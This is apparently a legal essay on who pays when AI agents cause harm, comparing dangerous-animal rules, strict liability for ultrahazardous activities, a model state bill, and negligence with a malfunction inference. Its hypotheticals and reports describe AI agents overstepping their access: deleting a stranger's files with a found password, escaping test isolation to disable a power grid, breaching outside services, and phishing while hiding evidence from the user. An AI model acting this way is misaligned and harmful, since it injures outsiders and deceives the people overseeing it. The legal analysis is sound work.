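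The classification may not matter very much in England, because after *Welsh* a keeper who knows how the species behaves in certain circumstances is liable even if this animal has never behaved that way. A developer who knew that agents in general sometimes destroy data when a task is blocked could not rely on the fact that its own agent had never done so. The classification could matter a great deal in New York, because *Flanders* overruled *Bard* only to the extent that *Bard* barred negligence claims, and did not extend strict liability to cases where the owner knew only about the animal's class. If a New York court treated each version of an AI system as a separate animal, evidence about other companies' agents might therefore support a negligence claim but not establish strict liability.

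Nobody has classified AI systems into species, which also makes the analogy difficult to apply. Biologists can tell a ranger that pythons neither fly nor carry venom. Stone and Stone observe that without some form of licensing, people who encounter a machine may not know its nature, and that machines, unlike wild animals, do not come in a finite number of species. A court could define the class as "AI agents", "agents with permission to delete files" or "this company's agents since 2025", and what the developer knew about the class would depend on the definition.

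### Safety tests as growling

A safety test that provokes bad behaviour can warn a developer of a dangerous tendency, much as a growl warns an animal's owner. Suppose that, before releasing the office agent's model, the developer gave it tasks that it could not complete with the access provided. In some runs the model deleted files to make room and used passwords it had found, and the developer published the result. Nobody had lost anything, but *Flanders* does not require a previous victim. The developer knew of the tendency, and the architect's loss resulted from it. If courts applied section 23 by analogy, these facts should be enough for strict liability.

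It would not help the company that its executives had not read the results. Under the Animals Act, what an employee in charge of the animal knows counts as the keeper's own knowledge, and the common law once held a father liable because of what his nine-year-old daughter knew. The bookkeeping firm is in a different position. English law requires actual knowledge, so a report that the firm never opened would probably not count against it. An American court could ask whether the firm had "reason to know". (Whether a customer is a keeper at all is a separate question.)

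Developers could object that testers often work hard to make a model misbehave. Even a placid dog may snap if a vet presses on a wound, and few people would call it vicious. The strength of this objection should depend on how closely the test resembles the accident. English courts have held that an untrained Alsatian's tendency to attack was a characteristic found in "particular circumstances", namely when it was roaming a scrapyard it regarded as its territory. Blocked tasks are an everyday circumstance for an office agent. If the model had deleted files only after testers told it that an enemy was about to destroy it, the test would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave when a storage drive is full.

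Low frequency is a weaker objection than *Turnbull* might suggest. The figure in the manual was the share of horses that react to the bridle that way, so most horses never would. But if a model deletes files in one run out of 200, every copy has that tendency, just as a dog that bites one visitor in 200 has a tendency to bite.

A more serious problem is that the one-bite rule rewards ignorance. A developer that tests thoroughly and publishes its findings creates evidence that can be used against it, while a competitor that never tested may escape liability for the first harm. New York addresses this by also considering what the owner should have known and by allowing negligence claims. Under that approach, a developer could be negligent for failing to run an obvious test.

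### Does a new version start with a clean record?

Developers replace their models every few months, so a rule that disregarded the record of earlier models would seldom apply to anyone. In the animal cases, a new model could be compared to a puppy, whose owner does not know that it will bite just because its mother does. It could also be compared to a dog that has been away for training, which is still the same dog. The Goodfellows had hired a trainer for their dog, and one of them later announced online that it no longer jumped. The court did not disregard the dog's earlier behavior because of the training, and it counted a fight the dog had got into at the trainer's as part of the evidence against the owners.

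A new version made by further training the old weights resembles the trained dog. If the developer was trying to stop the agent from deleting files, the attempt proves that it knew about the problem. A model trained from scratch is more like the puppy, although it will usually share much of its training data and many of its methods with the previous model. In either case, a sensible court would look at the developer's results from repeating the old test. If the new version passed convincingly and a different tendency caused the loss, the old result should not make the developer strictly liable. If the developer did not repeat the test, it had good reason to suspect that the danger remained.

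### Where the comparison breaks down

Animal law concentrates on keepers partly because animals have no manufacturer to sue. A keeper mainly chooses whether to have the animal and how to confine it, whereas an AI developer chooses the training data and the rewards and decides when the system is fit for release. This control strengthens the moral case for making the developer pay, but it also means that animal cases offer little guidance on dangers that somebody trained into a system. One of the few that come close, *Gloster v Greater Manchester Police* (2000), is discouraging. A police dog slipped his collar and bit an officer instead of the suspect. One of the appeal judges reasoned that the relevant characteristic was the ability to respond to training, which all German shepherds have, so section 2(2) did not apply. By that reasoning, a developer could escape strict liability for a model's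 dangerous habit by showing that the habit came from its own training.

Unlike an animal, an AI model can also be copied and used in many places at once. Suppose an office agent destroys an outsider's data once in ten million tasks. If a single animal had a tendency this rare, its keeper would almost certainly never see it. But if customers give copies of the agent 20 million tasks a day, the developer can expect two such incidents daily. Copying therefore makes it much more reasonable to hold the developer liable for dangerous tendencies it knows about, since it can collect reports from wherever the copies are used and correct all of them. Copying also means that one mistaken judgement about a model can lead to thousands of injuries before anyone notices.

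People deliberately misuse AI systems far more often than they use other people's animals to attack someone. If a criminal uses prompts to make an AI agent steal a client's files, section 510 does little to help the victim, because its list of contributing causes does not include deliberate wrongdoing by a third person.

Finally, animals rarely do harm at a distance. The horses that injured Mirvahedy had to gallop a mile, and a better fence might have stopped them. The office agent reached the architect's storage without leaving the bookkeeping firm's computers, and its victim could have been on another continent. The kind of damage differs too. The Restatement's animal rules cover physical harm, meaning injury to people, land or tangible property. Whether deleted drawings count as damaged property would therefore matter as much here as in negligence, and victims of fraud by an AI system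 would find it even harder to recover compensation.

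## The case for treating frontier AI as an ultrahazardous activity

A rule similar to the one on dangerous animals covers dangerous activities. Under the scienter rule, the victim must show that the keeper knew a particular animal had a dangerous tendency. For dangerous activities, a judge classifies the activity as a whole, and anyone who carries it on is strictly liable for the kind of harm that makes it dangerous. If a demolition crew sets off dynamite and a rock hits a passer-by, the company must pay, even if the crew measured the charge properly and cleared the street. Some lawyers want courts or legislatures to treat frontier AI the same way.

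### From a flooded mine to the Restatement

The doctrine began with *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). John Rylands, a mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir in Lancashire, and they failed to seal some old mine shafts they found under the site. When the reservoir filled, water burst through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands had not known about the shafts and had not been careless himself, but the House of Lords held him liable. It approved a lower-court judge's statement that someone who brings onto land "anything likely to do mischief if it escapes" must keep it in at his peril. That judge had reasoned partly from old cases on straying cattle. Lord Cairns added that the use of the land must be "non-natural", which later judges took to mean unusual or specially dangerous.

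English judges have kept the rule narrow. Something must escape from land that the defendant controls, and only people with an interest in the affected land can sue. American courts gradually turned it into a rule about activities. The first Restatement called them "ultrahazardous". The Restatement (Second) called them "abnormally dangerous", and its section 520 lists six factors for a court to weigh:

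1. a high degree of risk of some harm to people, land or belongings;
2. the likelihood that the harm will be great;
3. the inability to eliminate the risk by taking reasonable care;
4. the extent to which the activity is not a matter of common usage;
5. the inappropriateness of the activity to the place;
6. the extent to which the danger outweighs the activity's value to the community.

Henson (2024) reports in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* that most American courts use this six-factor version. A single factor is not enough, but a court need not find all six. Most judges first consider whether reasonable care would deal with the risk, because if it would, they apply negligence.

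Section 20 of the Restatement (Third) has only two requirements. The activity must create "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

### A foreseeable danger, but not a foreseeable accident

Strict liability for an ultrahazardous activity applies however careful the defendant was. It requires that the activity's danger be foreseeable, even if the particular accident was not. In *Guille v. Swan* (1822), a balloonist came down in a New York vegetable garden, and the crowd that rushed in to help him trampled the plants. Nobody could steer a balloon accurately then, so he could not have known that he would land in that garden. He still had to pay for all the damage, including the crowd's, because anyone who goes up in a balloon near a city knows that it will come down somewhere and that people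 will run to see it.

In England, strict liability under the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* does not give victims relief for harm that was unpredictable in kind. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), workers at a tannery had for years spilled small amounts of a cleaning solvent, which seeped through the concrete floor into the chalk below and travelled more than a mile to a borehole that supplied drinking water. The water company spent nearly £1 million on a new source. Lord Goff called storing such chemicals an "almost classic case of non-natural use", which is the kind of use the rule covers. But the claim failed because the rule also requires damage of a foreseeable type, and a reasonable supervisor at the time would have expected, at most, that a large spill might overcome somebody with its fumes.

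Strict liability also extends only to the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill Co.* (1954), a company was blasting a path for a logging road in Washington state. The noise frightened mother mink on a farm two and a quarter miles away, and they killed their kittens. The farmer told the company, which went on blasting. The trial judge held it strictly liable for the kittens that died after this warning, but the state's Supreme Court reversed. Blasting is ultrahazardous because it throws debris and shakes buildings, not because it upsets nervous animals at a distance. The company's knowledge of the harm made no difference, although knowing that a dog is vicious would make its owner strictly liable. Similarly, if courts classified frontier AI as ultrahazardous because models may break into computer systems, a user who missed a tax deadline after relying on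 a model's advice would still have to prove negligence.

*Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990) sets a further limit on strict liability, which may be the most important one for AI. American Cyanamid shipped 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a flammable and toxic chemical, by rail from Louisiana to New Jersey. The tank car leaked in a yard near Chicago, and about 3,000 people had to leave their homes. The railway that ran the yard spent almost $1 million on decontamination and sued American Cyanamid. Judge Richard Posner, writing for a federal appeals court, rejected strict liability. The chemical had not corroded the car, and careful maintenance and inspection can prevent such leaks, so he thought negligence law was adequate. He also called abnormal dangerousness "a property not of substances, but of activities". A court would therefore have to consider a particular activity,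 such as training a model, testing it or letting customers run it, rather than AI in general.

Whether care can eliminate a risk depends on the technology available. The balloonist of 1822 could not choose where to land, but a modern pilot has far more control. AI might likewise qualify as ultrahazardous only until someone learns how to control it reliably.

### Why frontier AI might qualify

Weil bases his argument on this gap in knowledge. Suppose a developer does all the standard safety training and testing, but a user bypasses the model's safeguards and uses it to run a huge internet scam. Weil expects a negligence claim to fail, even if the developer's engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. He quotes a 2024 letter to California lawmakers in which Anthropic, a frontier developer, called AI safety "a nascent field where best practices are the subject of original scientific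 research". If the best known practices may be inadequate, a company can follow all of them and still create a serious risk, which is what section 20 requires.

Weil would hold developers liable only for foreseeable harms that result from the activity's inherent danger, so the limits in *Cambridge Water* and *Foster* could still apply. His main paper on the subject, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, also considers "a capacious concept of foreseeability" for AI cases. If the danger were described broadly enough, few accidents would fall outside it.

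In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), Duke law professor Keith Porcaro focuses on hacking. He points out that developers themselves say models are rapidly getting better at exploiting security flaws. The models' guardrails will always be imperfect, and Porcaro compares the remaining risk to the stray debris that blasting produces despite every precaution. Strict liability would also spare jurors from interpreting cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care requires.

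Porcaro's "perfect example" is the series of break-ins by an OpenAI model during testing in July 2026. The model breached at least four outside services, and OpenAI did not realise it was responsible until nearly a week after the first known breach. But Porcaro also writes that OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards. If so, the episode, like the leaking tank car, is better evidence of carelessness than of a danger that care cannot remove. A break-in during a well-guarded test would support the argument much more strongly.

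Henson applies the six factors to software that hospitals use to select patients for extra care. The software predicted patients' future costs and treated these as a measure of need. Less money had historically been spent on Black patients' care, so the software selected them less often than equally sick white patients. When researchers and the manufacturer changed the software to predict health as well as cost, the bias fell by 84 percent. Henson treats the remaining 16 percent as a risk that care could not eliminate, and concludes that three of the six factors favour strict liability. But the example seems to suit negligence better, because one change removed most of the bias and Henson accepts that a court might find this harm reasonably foreseeable.

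Henson goes further and proposes a new test for AI. It would drop common usage and place from the list of factors and add one for harms that nobody could have foreseen, however careful they were. A court that found the harm unforeseeable could classify the activity as abnormally dangerous on that factor alone. Henson's example is based on a study in which AI models could tell patients' race from X-rays, although nobody had trained them to do this and the researchers could not explain how they did it. Henson imagines a cancer detector that acquires the same ability and misdiagnoses Black patients more often as a result.

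Henson would treat an unforeseeable danger as a reason for strict liability, which would reverse the usual rule, found in both the Restatement (Third) and *Cambridge Water*, that the danger must be foreseeable. Henson's main precedent is nuclear energy, which Congress described in 1946 as a field "in which unknown factors are involved". But that passage was about how civilian nuclear power would affect society, the economy and politics. Scientists already knew that radiation could kill people, so the example supports strict liability for known dangers with uncertain consequences, as in Weil's version of the argument.

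The two positions are closer if a court accepts a very general description of the danger. Every developer can now foresee that its models will sometimes do something harmful and unexpected. If that were enough, Henson's cancer detector would qualify under the existing test, but so might almost anything new. The tannery in *Cambridge Water* could have foreseen that a toxic solvent might do some unexpected harm, but the House of Lords required more.

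### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

A legislature could settle the classification by statute. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026) offers a model bill for state legislatures to adopt, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, published on 24 July. The bill would declare the development, training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity "within the meaning of the common law".

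The draft bill covers "frontier AI developers", meaning companies that have carried out a training run of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that develop, maintain or control a frontier model. The draft puts the 10^26 figure in square brackets, presumably so that states can change it. A frontier model is one that can handle at least two kinds of intellectual task and could cause a catastrophe. If several such developers contributed to a harmful model, the victim can recover the whole loss from any of them. The bill exempts independent deployers, distributors, cloud providers, users and universities, but they can still be sued under other laws.

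**What harm counts.** The bill applies when an AI model's harm reaches any of four thresholds:

- 100 deaths;
- substantial injury or illness to 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion in property damage.

The bill counts deaths and injuries from a single event or from everything a developer's models do in twelve months, so it could cover a long series of individual deaths as well as a single disaster. If 99 people died, their families would have to rely on existing law, but one more death in the same period would let all 100 families use the strict rule.

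A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously, that it "acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design", or that it had intelligence or intent of its own. This goes further than existing California law, which bars defendants from blaming an autonomous AI system but lets them dispute foreseeability.

It is less clear whether a developer could still argue that the type of harm was unforeseeable. The bill makes developers liable for "all catastrophic harm" that their models cause. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, it limits this to "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm within five years of release. A court might infer that foreseeability does not matter for other models. But the bill also adopts the common law's category of abnormally dangerous activities, so developers could argue that it adopts the category's limits too, including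 the need for a foreseeable danger. To settle the point, legislators would need to add a sentence saying whether the harm must be foreseeable.

**Caps and insurance.** The bill does not cap damages or require insurance, but it limits the civil penalties a state attorney general can seek to $5 million per violation, except where the harm involves critical infrastructure. Developers could not use contracts to pass their liability on to customers, and victims would have six years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the injury. Weil favours an insurance requirement. A Harvard College (2026) notice for one of his talks describes a framework in which the required cover would increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

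The Future of Life Institute's two-page summary gives two reasons for strict liability: the public cannot trust powerful AI companies to take reasonable care, and the risk is high even with safeguards in place. Only the second reason makes AI development resemble blasting. Distrust alone would justify inspections or better access to evidence in negligence cases.

### The office agent and a failed power grid

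The doctrine's effect would depend on the accident. The office agent deleted an architect's drawings worth $400,000. In a much worse hypothetical case, a developer is testing an unreleased model's hacking skills on an isolated network and has taken every precaution that specialists recommend. The model finds an unknown flaw in the isolation, seeks more computing power, and disables the controls of a regional electricity grid. The grid is down for four days in January, and 150 people die.

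The table applies the six factors of section 520 to both.

| Factor | Office agent | Power grid |
|---|---|---|
| High degree of risk | Unknown, because nobody has a reliable rate | Also unknown, but the possible harm is enormous |
| Great harm | A serious financial loss, with no injuries | 150 deaths |
| Care cannot eliminate the risk | Doubtful, since human approval of deletions would have saved the drawings | Yes, if the precautions really were the best available |
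| Not in common usage | Doubtful, because ordinary offices use such agents | Yes, because few companies test such models |
| Inappropriate place | No | Uncertain, because network connections matter more than location |
| Danger outweighs value | Unlikely | Open to dispute |

A court would probably require the architect to prove negligence. The third factor weighs especially heavily against the claim, because someone could have required approval for deletions and removed the former contractor's password. Under *Indiana Harbor*, an accident that ordinary care would prevent belongs in negligence. Section 20 of the Restatement (Third) leads to the same result, because it requires a risk of physical harm that remains even when everyone involved uses reasonable care.

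The families of the grid victims have a much better case under both versions. They do not need to show that a catastrophe was probable, because the commentary to section 520 explains that an activity can be abnormally dangerous even though an accident is quite unlikely, if the potential harm is great enough, as in a nuclear explosion. *Foster* would not bar their claim, since deaths from a power failure are among the main reasons to fear a model that can hack. Their case is weakest in assuming that the developer took every sensible precaution. The developer would have an incentive to argue that better isolation was available, because that would move the case into negligence, but in doing so it would come close to admitting that it had been careless.

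In England, *Rylands* itself would not help the architect or the bereaved families, even if a judge accepted that a model could "escape" through a network cable. The rule covers only damage to an interest in land, and their claims would be for other kinds of harm.

The model bill would clearly cover the grid failure, both because of the deaths and because electricity is critical infrastructure. It would not cover the architect's loss alone. If the same model destroyed outsiders' files twice a day, with an average loss of $400,000, the total would be $292 million a year, well below the $1 billion threshold. Even if deleted files count as damaged property, reaching the threshold would take more than 2,500 such losses in twelve months.

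A bioweapon attack would raise a different problem, because a person would have chosen to do the harm. As with wild animals, the Restatement (Second) does not expressly extend strict liability to harm that someone else causes deliberately. Some courts have imposed it anyway. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves blew up an explosives storage site in Alaska to hide their theft, and the state's Supreme Court held the companies responsible for the site strictly liable for damage to nearby property. A developer whose model had helped terrorists would reply that it sold a service and did not store explosives, and courts have usually declined to apply this kind of liability to those who merely sell dangerous things. The model bill would largely avoid this dispute, because it covers all catastrophic harm that a frontier model causes.

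### Could AI become too common?

Driving kills many people, but the law does not treat it as ultrahazardous, largely because nearly everyone does it. The commentary to the Restatement (Third) explains that when an activity "has become common and normal", the public worries less about whether it is acceptable. If most offices and households use AI agents, developers could argue that AI is not ultrahazardous for the same reason.

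Weil answers in his main paper that training frontier models is clearly not in common usage, because it requires so much computing power that few organisations can do it. This argument works for training and for tests of unreleased models, as in the grid example, but it is less convincing once the public has access. The same commentary treats the supply of electricity and gas as common, even though a single company may run the wires or pipes, because the service reaches most buildings in the community. A court could easily view a widely used AI model in the same way.

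Henson argues that people cannot accept risks they don't know about. In a Pew Research Center survey, only 30 percent of Americans recognised all six everyday uses of AI described. Insurers have also used algorithms to cut off payment for older patients' care without telling the patients. Such hidden uses make it harder to infer public consent, but the argument is weaker for office agents and chatbots, whose users know what they are using. The risk to outsiders such as the architect may be a better reason not to rely on consent, though courts have not applied that reasoning to pedestrians and cars.

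### Losses without physical damage

Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally reserved the ultrahazardous activity doctrine for activities that threaten injury or property damage, not stolen data or lost money. Henson likewise excludes purely financial harm. This limit rules out many of the most likely claims against AI developers, including those over fraud and most data breaches. Porcaro hopes that courts will extend the doctrine, "especially in cases where cyber risks cross over to physical harm". Courts would need to extend it only slightly to cover an attack that stops a hospital's ventilators, because patients suffer physical injuries. To cover the theft of a customer list, they would have to abandon a limit that both modern Restatements contain.

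A legislature can extend the rule more openly. The model bill covers any significant disruption of critical infrastructure, even if it injures no one and breaks nothing. It also covers disruption of other assets if it would have a "debilitating impact" on the state's security, economy, public health or safety. A cyberattack that froze a state's payment systems might qualify even if everyone eventually got their money back.

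### Which models are dangerous enough?

AI has no obvious boundary, so it is harder to decide who is using it than who is blasting with dynamite. Ball notes that AI may be hard to distinguish in practice from old-fashioned software, depending on the definition. A rule for all AI would include spam filters, and a rule for "dangerous capabilities" would require someone to decide which capabilities count and how to measure them.

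The Future of Life Institute defines its boundary partly by computing power, but its documents differ on how. According to the summary, the bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bill itself applies this threshold to the developer rather than the model. A large company that had once trained a model above the threshold would be liable for a catastrophe caused by a much smaller model, if the other conditions were met. A small company that built an equally dangerous model with less computing power would not be liable under the bill. Computing power is easy to measure, but it becomes a worse guide to what a model can do as training methods improve.

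The other part of the boundary, that the model could cause a catastrophe, is closer to what matters. It will be easy to establish after a disaster, but beforehand a developer may not know whether its model qualifies, and so whether to prepare for strict liability. Weil's proposal to match insurance to dangerous capabilities has the same difficulty, and he acknowledges that regulators would need better ways to test models and estimate risk. The uncertainty about borderline models matters less for the largest developers, who should expect their best models to qualify.

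### Disagreement about the size of the risk

Section 20 requires a "highly significant" risk, and experts disagree about whether frontier AI poses one. In his main paper, Weil expects this to be disputed. Judges, not juries, decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, so a judge would have to choose between specialists who fear mass deaths and others who consider those fears speculative. In cases about explosives, judges could instead rely on a long record of accidents.

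Weil's best evidence is what developers themselves have said. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. A company whose chief executive signed it will have trouble arguing in court that a serious danger was unforeseeable. But the statement gives no probability, and it concerns future systems at least as much as present ones. It is therefore much weaker evidence that a particular model posed a highly significant risk when it caused harm than it is that the danger was foreseeable. Test results on the model itself would be more useful for showing that level of risk.

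Rachum-Twaig also lists abnormally dangerous activities among the tort doctrines that suit AI robots poorly. Some of this disagreement is about scope. A court that called an unreleased hacking model ultrahazardous would not have to say the same of a household robot or an invoicing agent, and most of the arguments for strict liability are much weaker for those.

### No ruling so far

No court appears to have applied the doctrine to an AI system. At the end of July 2026, Porcaro wrote that it was only "a matter of time" before someone tried, perhaps after a data breach or a scam. In October, Stanciuc reported that the White House wanted to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe (*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026). Experts warned that existing law might not cover agents that go out of control, and members of Congress were drafting bills. Later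 that month, Weil called for three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct (*Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, 2026). Because tort law is mostly state law, one state's courts or legislature could adopt strict liability while others kept negligence, and a developer with customers across the country would face both rules.

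## The case for keeping negligence and inferring fault from malfunction

States that keep negligence could still make it easier for victims to use. Ramakrishnan makes the fullest case for this approach, defending negligence as the main rule for frontier AI but admitting two serious gaps in it and proposing ways for judges to fill them without waiting for legislation.

### One duty for many kinds of accident

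His main argument for negligence is its breadth. A general-purpose model can injure people in many ways, several of which involve no customer or sale. An employee might steal the weights of a dangerous model. A foreign spy might intercept a copy on its way to a government laboratory. (OpenAI staff have carried a model's weights to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases, with armed guards.) A developer might give away a model online without testing it, and a teenager who downloads it might harm himself at its urging. A developer might use an unreleased model to find customers on message boards, where it encourages a psychotic man's delusions about his brother until the man attacks his brother.

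The duty to take reasonable care can cover all of these accidents, as long as the physical harm is foreseeable, while rules about defective products or employees' wrongs cover only some. A careless owner may still be liable when a thief causes the harm. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's Supreme Court recognised that whoever holds anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use.

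Strict liability for ultrahazardous activities could also cover theft and internal use, so breadth of coverage alone does not decide between that rule and negligence. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability would require judges to decide which models are "abnormally dangerous", when one can run a whole cyberattack by itself, another can find flaws in sophisticated code, and a third can find them only in simple code. Judges would end up comparing the risk of releasing each model with the reasons for releasing it, which negligence law already requires. He also thinks strict liability would discourage uses of AI that benefit outsiders.

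Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, give a different argument for negligence. Liability in criminal, copyright and free-speech law often depends on what someone intended. They argue that today's AI agents do not have intentions as people do, so a company might escape liability by giving a task to software. They would instead apply objective standards, such as reasonable care, to the people who design, deploy and use the software.

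### What negligence misses

The architect whose drawings the office agent deleted would have to prove that somebody was careless, and the developer holds most of the evidence. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) observes that AI companies often claim they cannot know how an algorithm reached a harmful decision. Ramakrishnan nevertheless expects most victims of egregious behaviour to find proof of carelessness, given enough time and money. Adam Raine's parents, for example, allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week.

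Expert evidence can cost more than a claim is worth. Suppose the architect has a 60 percent chance of winning $400,000, but only after paying experts $250,000 to reconstruct the developer's testing. The claim is worth $240,000 before that expense, so pursuing it would lose $10,000 on average. Willing experts may also be scarce, because many of the leading independent evaluators used to work for the developers, may still own shares in them, and need their permission to study the models.

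Other victims could prove carelessness and still lose, a problem Ramakrishnan calls the "remedial black hole". In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly prepared an audit report, and a lender who relied on it lost money. New York's highest court refused compensation because the accountants had no duty to protect a stranger from purely financial loss. The same reasoning would defeat a claim by someone defrauded by a badly tested AI sales agent. Ramakrishnan compares the agent to a famous stock trader's parrot that escapes and starts talking about the markets. Anyone who loses money by following the parrot's tips has no claim against the trader, and existing doctrine does not distinguish the two cases.

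Negligence law is also reluctant to compensate emotional harm or wrongful detention. If a chatbot draws a child into sexual conversations, or an automated security system locks an innocent shopper inside a shop, the victim may have no claim.

### A duty modelled on crimes and intentional torts

Judges could fill this gap by imposing a general duty to avoid causing financial or emotional harm, but Ramakrishnan thinks this would go much too far. Developers might have to compensate users who grieve when a favourite model is retired, and a programming teacher might be liable for a pupil's online fraud. He proposes that developers instead have a narrower duty to take reasonable care not to create and release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) similarly proposes that developers design agents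 to obey human laws.

Ramakrishnan's best precedent is *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023). An investment bank's employee had defrauded outsiders, and New York's highest court let them sue the bank for careless supervision, although their loss was purely financial. The bank knew, or should have known, from the employee's past behaviour that he might commit fraud. This reasoning resembles the scienter rule for dogs. It supports a claim against a developer whose tests had revealed deception, but is less helpful against one that knew only that AI models in general can deceive. Ramakrishnan answers that a developer has a closer connection to the wrong than the bank did, because it made the agent rather than merely hiring it.

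The new duty could help the architect if a court decided that deleting the drawings caused only financial loss. A person who knowingly used someone else's password to enter the architect's storage would probably have committed a computer crime, but it is unclear whether the agent knew whose storage it was. Ramakrishnan argues that doubts about AI intentions are unfounded because an agent that chooses means to reach its goals has intentions in the sense the law needs. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, without making the system a legal person.

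A court could often avoid the philosophical dispute by asking what it would infer about a person who left the same activity log. If the agent had noted that the files belonged to an architect and deleted them anyway, the court could easily compare the deletion to a crime. If the agent had mistaken the folder for the bookkeeping firm's old archive, the same act by a person would be an honest mistake, and this version of the duty would not apply.

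### Accidents that speak for themselves

To deal with the cost of proving carelessness, Ramakrishnan adapts an old rule, *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". The classic case is *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), in which a barrel of flour fell from a Liverpool warehouse onto a man in the street. He could not say what the workers had done wrong, but barrels do not usually fall out of warehouses when handled carefully, so the court let him rely on the accident itself as evidence of carelessness.

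An older version of the rule requires the defendant to have had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. The architect would have trouble showing this, because the developer trained the model, the bookkeeping firm chose its permissions and a contractor left the password. Ramakrishnan prefers the Restatement (Third) version, which requires the accident to be of a type that ordinarily results from negligence by a class of people that includes the defendant.

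His malfunction inference would apply this idea to a model that behaves in a clearly flawed way. He suggests several definitions of a malfunction:

- behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it;
- behaviour that violates society's clear and specific expectations of safety;
- behaviour that contradicts the developer's own specific intentions for the model, or intentions it was careless not to have.

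Encouraging a user to commit suicide would count as a malfunction, but a plausible misdiagnosis would not, because even good doctors make such mistakes. The office agent's deletion should count even if the agent misidentified the files' owner, since people clearly expect a bookkeeping tool not to destroy a stranger's work.

In the weaker form of the inference, the malfunction is enough to get the case to a jury, which may, but need not, find the developer careless. In the stronger form, the jury must find for the victim unless the developer proves it was careful. The table shows how each rule would affect the architect's claim against the developer, assuming the architect can establish everything except fault.

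| Rule | What the architect must show about fault | If the jury cannot decide whether the developer was careful | If the developer proves it was careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Specific evidence of carelessness | Architect loses | Architect loses |
| Weaker inference | The malfunction | Architect loses | Architect loses |
| Stronger inference | The malfunction | Architect wins | Architect loses |
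| Strict liability | Nothing | Architect wins | Architect wins |

Under the weaker form, the architect could present the activity log and rest the case. The developer would then have good reason to produce its test results, because a jury that heard only the architect's evidence might well infer negligence. Under the stronger form, missing records would hurt the developer even more, because it would lose if it could not explain what it had tested or why it thought the agent was safe enough to release.

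### How good is the inference?

Ramakrishnan argues that an egregious malfunction strongly suggests that the developer either skipped a precaution that would have revealed a serious risk or knew about the risk and released the model anyway. But the developer may instead have tested the model properly, found the risk small, and been unlucky. How often this happens depends on how much difference care makes to the chance of a malfunction.

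Suppose office agents carry out 100 million tasks, 80 million of them on models from careful developers and 20 million on models from careless ones. Agents on the careful developers' models break into an outsider's storage once in 10 million tasks, and agents on the careless developers' models do so five times as often. The first group would commit eight break-ins and the second ten. A jury that inferred carelessness from every break-in would be right in ten of 18 cases, or 56 percent. If carelessness only doubled the rate, the jury would be right in four of 12 cases, or 33 percent.

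Nobody has reliable figures of this kind for a new model, so the inference is weakest where the rate of harm is unpredictable. It is also weakest where even the best available care cannot prevent a malfunction, because the malfunction is then poor evidence that care was lacking. Weil's argument for strict liability is strongest in these same cases. These problems matter less for the weaker form, since jurors can hear the developer's side and reject the inference. The stronger form needs a further justification, such as the developer's much better access to the evidence.

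### Would the missing precaution have helped?

A developer may have been careless without its carelessness causing the loss. In the example, careless developers' agents committed ten of the 18 break-ins, but two of those ten would have happened anyway. Carelessness therefore caused only eight of the 18, or 44 percent.

Weil thinks this requirement will prevent many deserving victims from recovering damages. He imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides the evidence from the user. The victims would have to name a specific precaution that the developer failed to take and show that it would have prevented the theft, which may be impossible if nobody understands why the model behaved as it did.

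Ramakrishnan's reply relies on judges being willing to require less proof of causation. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a patient took twice the maximum dose of a drug for a month because of a mistaken prescription, and later developed a rare and fatal lung disease. It was hard to show that the extra dose had caused the disease, since the drug might have done so at the permitted dose. The court, in an opinion by Calabresi, let her side win because overdoses are dangerous in just this way. Judges have gone further in other cases. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), the crew found a sailor missing more than five hours after anyone had last seen him. He had fallen overboard, and the captain made no attempt to rescue him. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the court ordered full compensation.

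*Zuchowicz* only partly fits AI cases. The government admitted that the prescription was negligent, and the maximum dose gave the court a clear line between safe and careless conduct. In an AI case, the developer will usually deny carelessness, and no comparable limit exists. Abraham (2013) also warns in *Self-Proving Causation* that judges in cases like *Zuchowicz* often have only intuition to guide them. Intuitions about drug overdoses come from long experience, but few judges have intuitions about how an extra month of training would have changed a model. If a court inferred carelessness from the malfunction and then causation from the carelessness, the whole case would depend on the malfunction alone.

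The rules on warnings help the architect more. When a company fails to warn of a danger, many courts presume that people would have heeded a warning. If the developer knew that its agent used passwords it found but didn't warn anyone, a court could presume that the bookkeeping firm would have restricted the agent's access, and the architect would not need to explain the model's inner workings.

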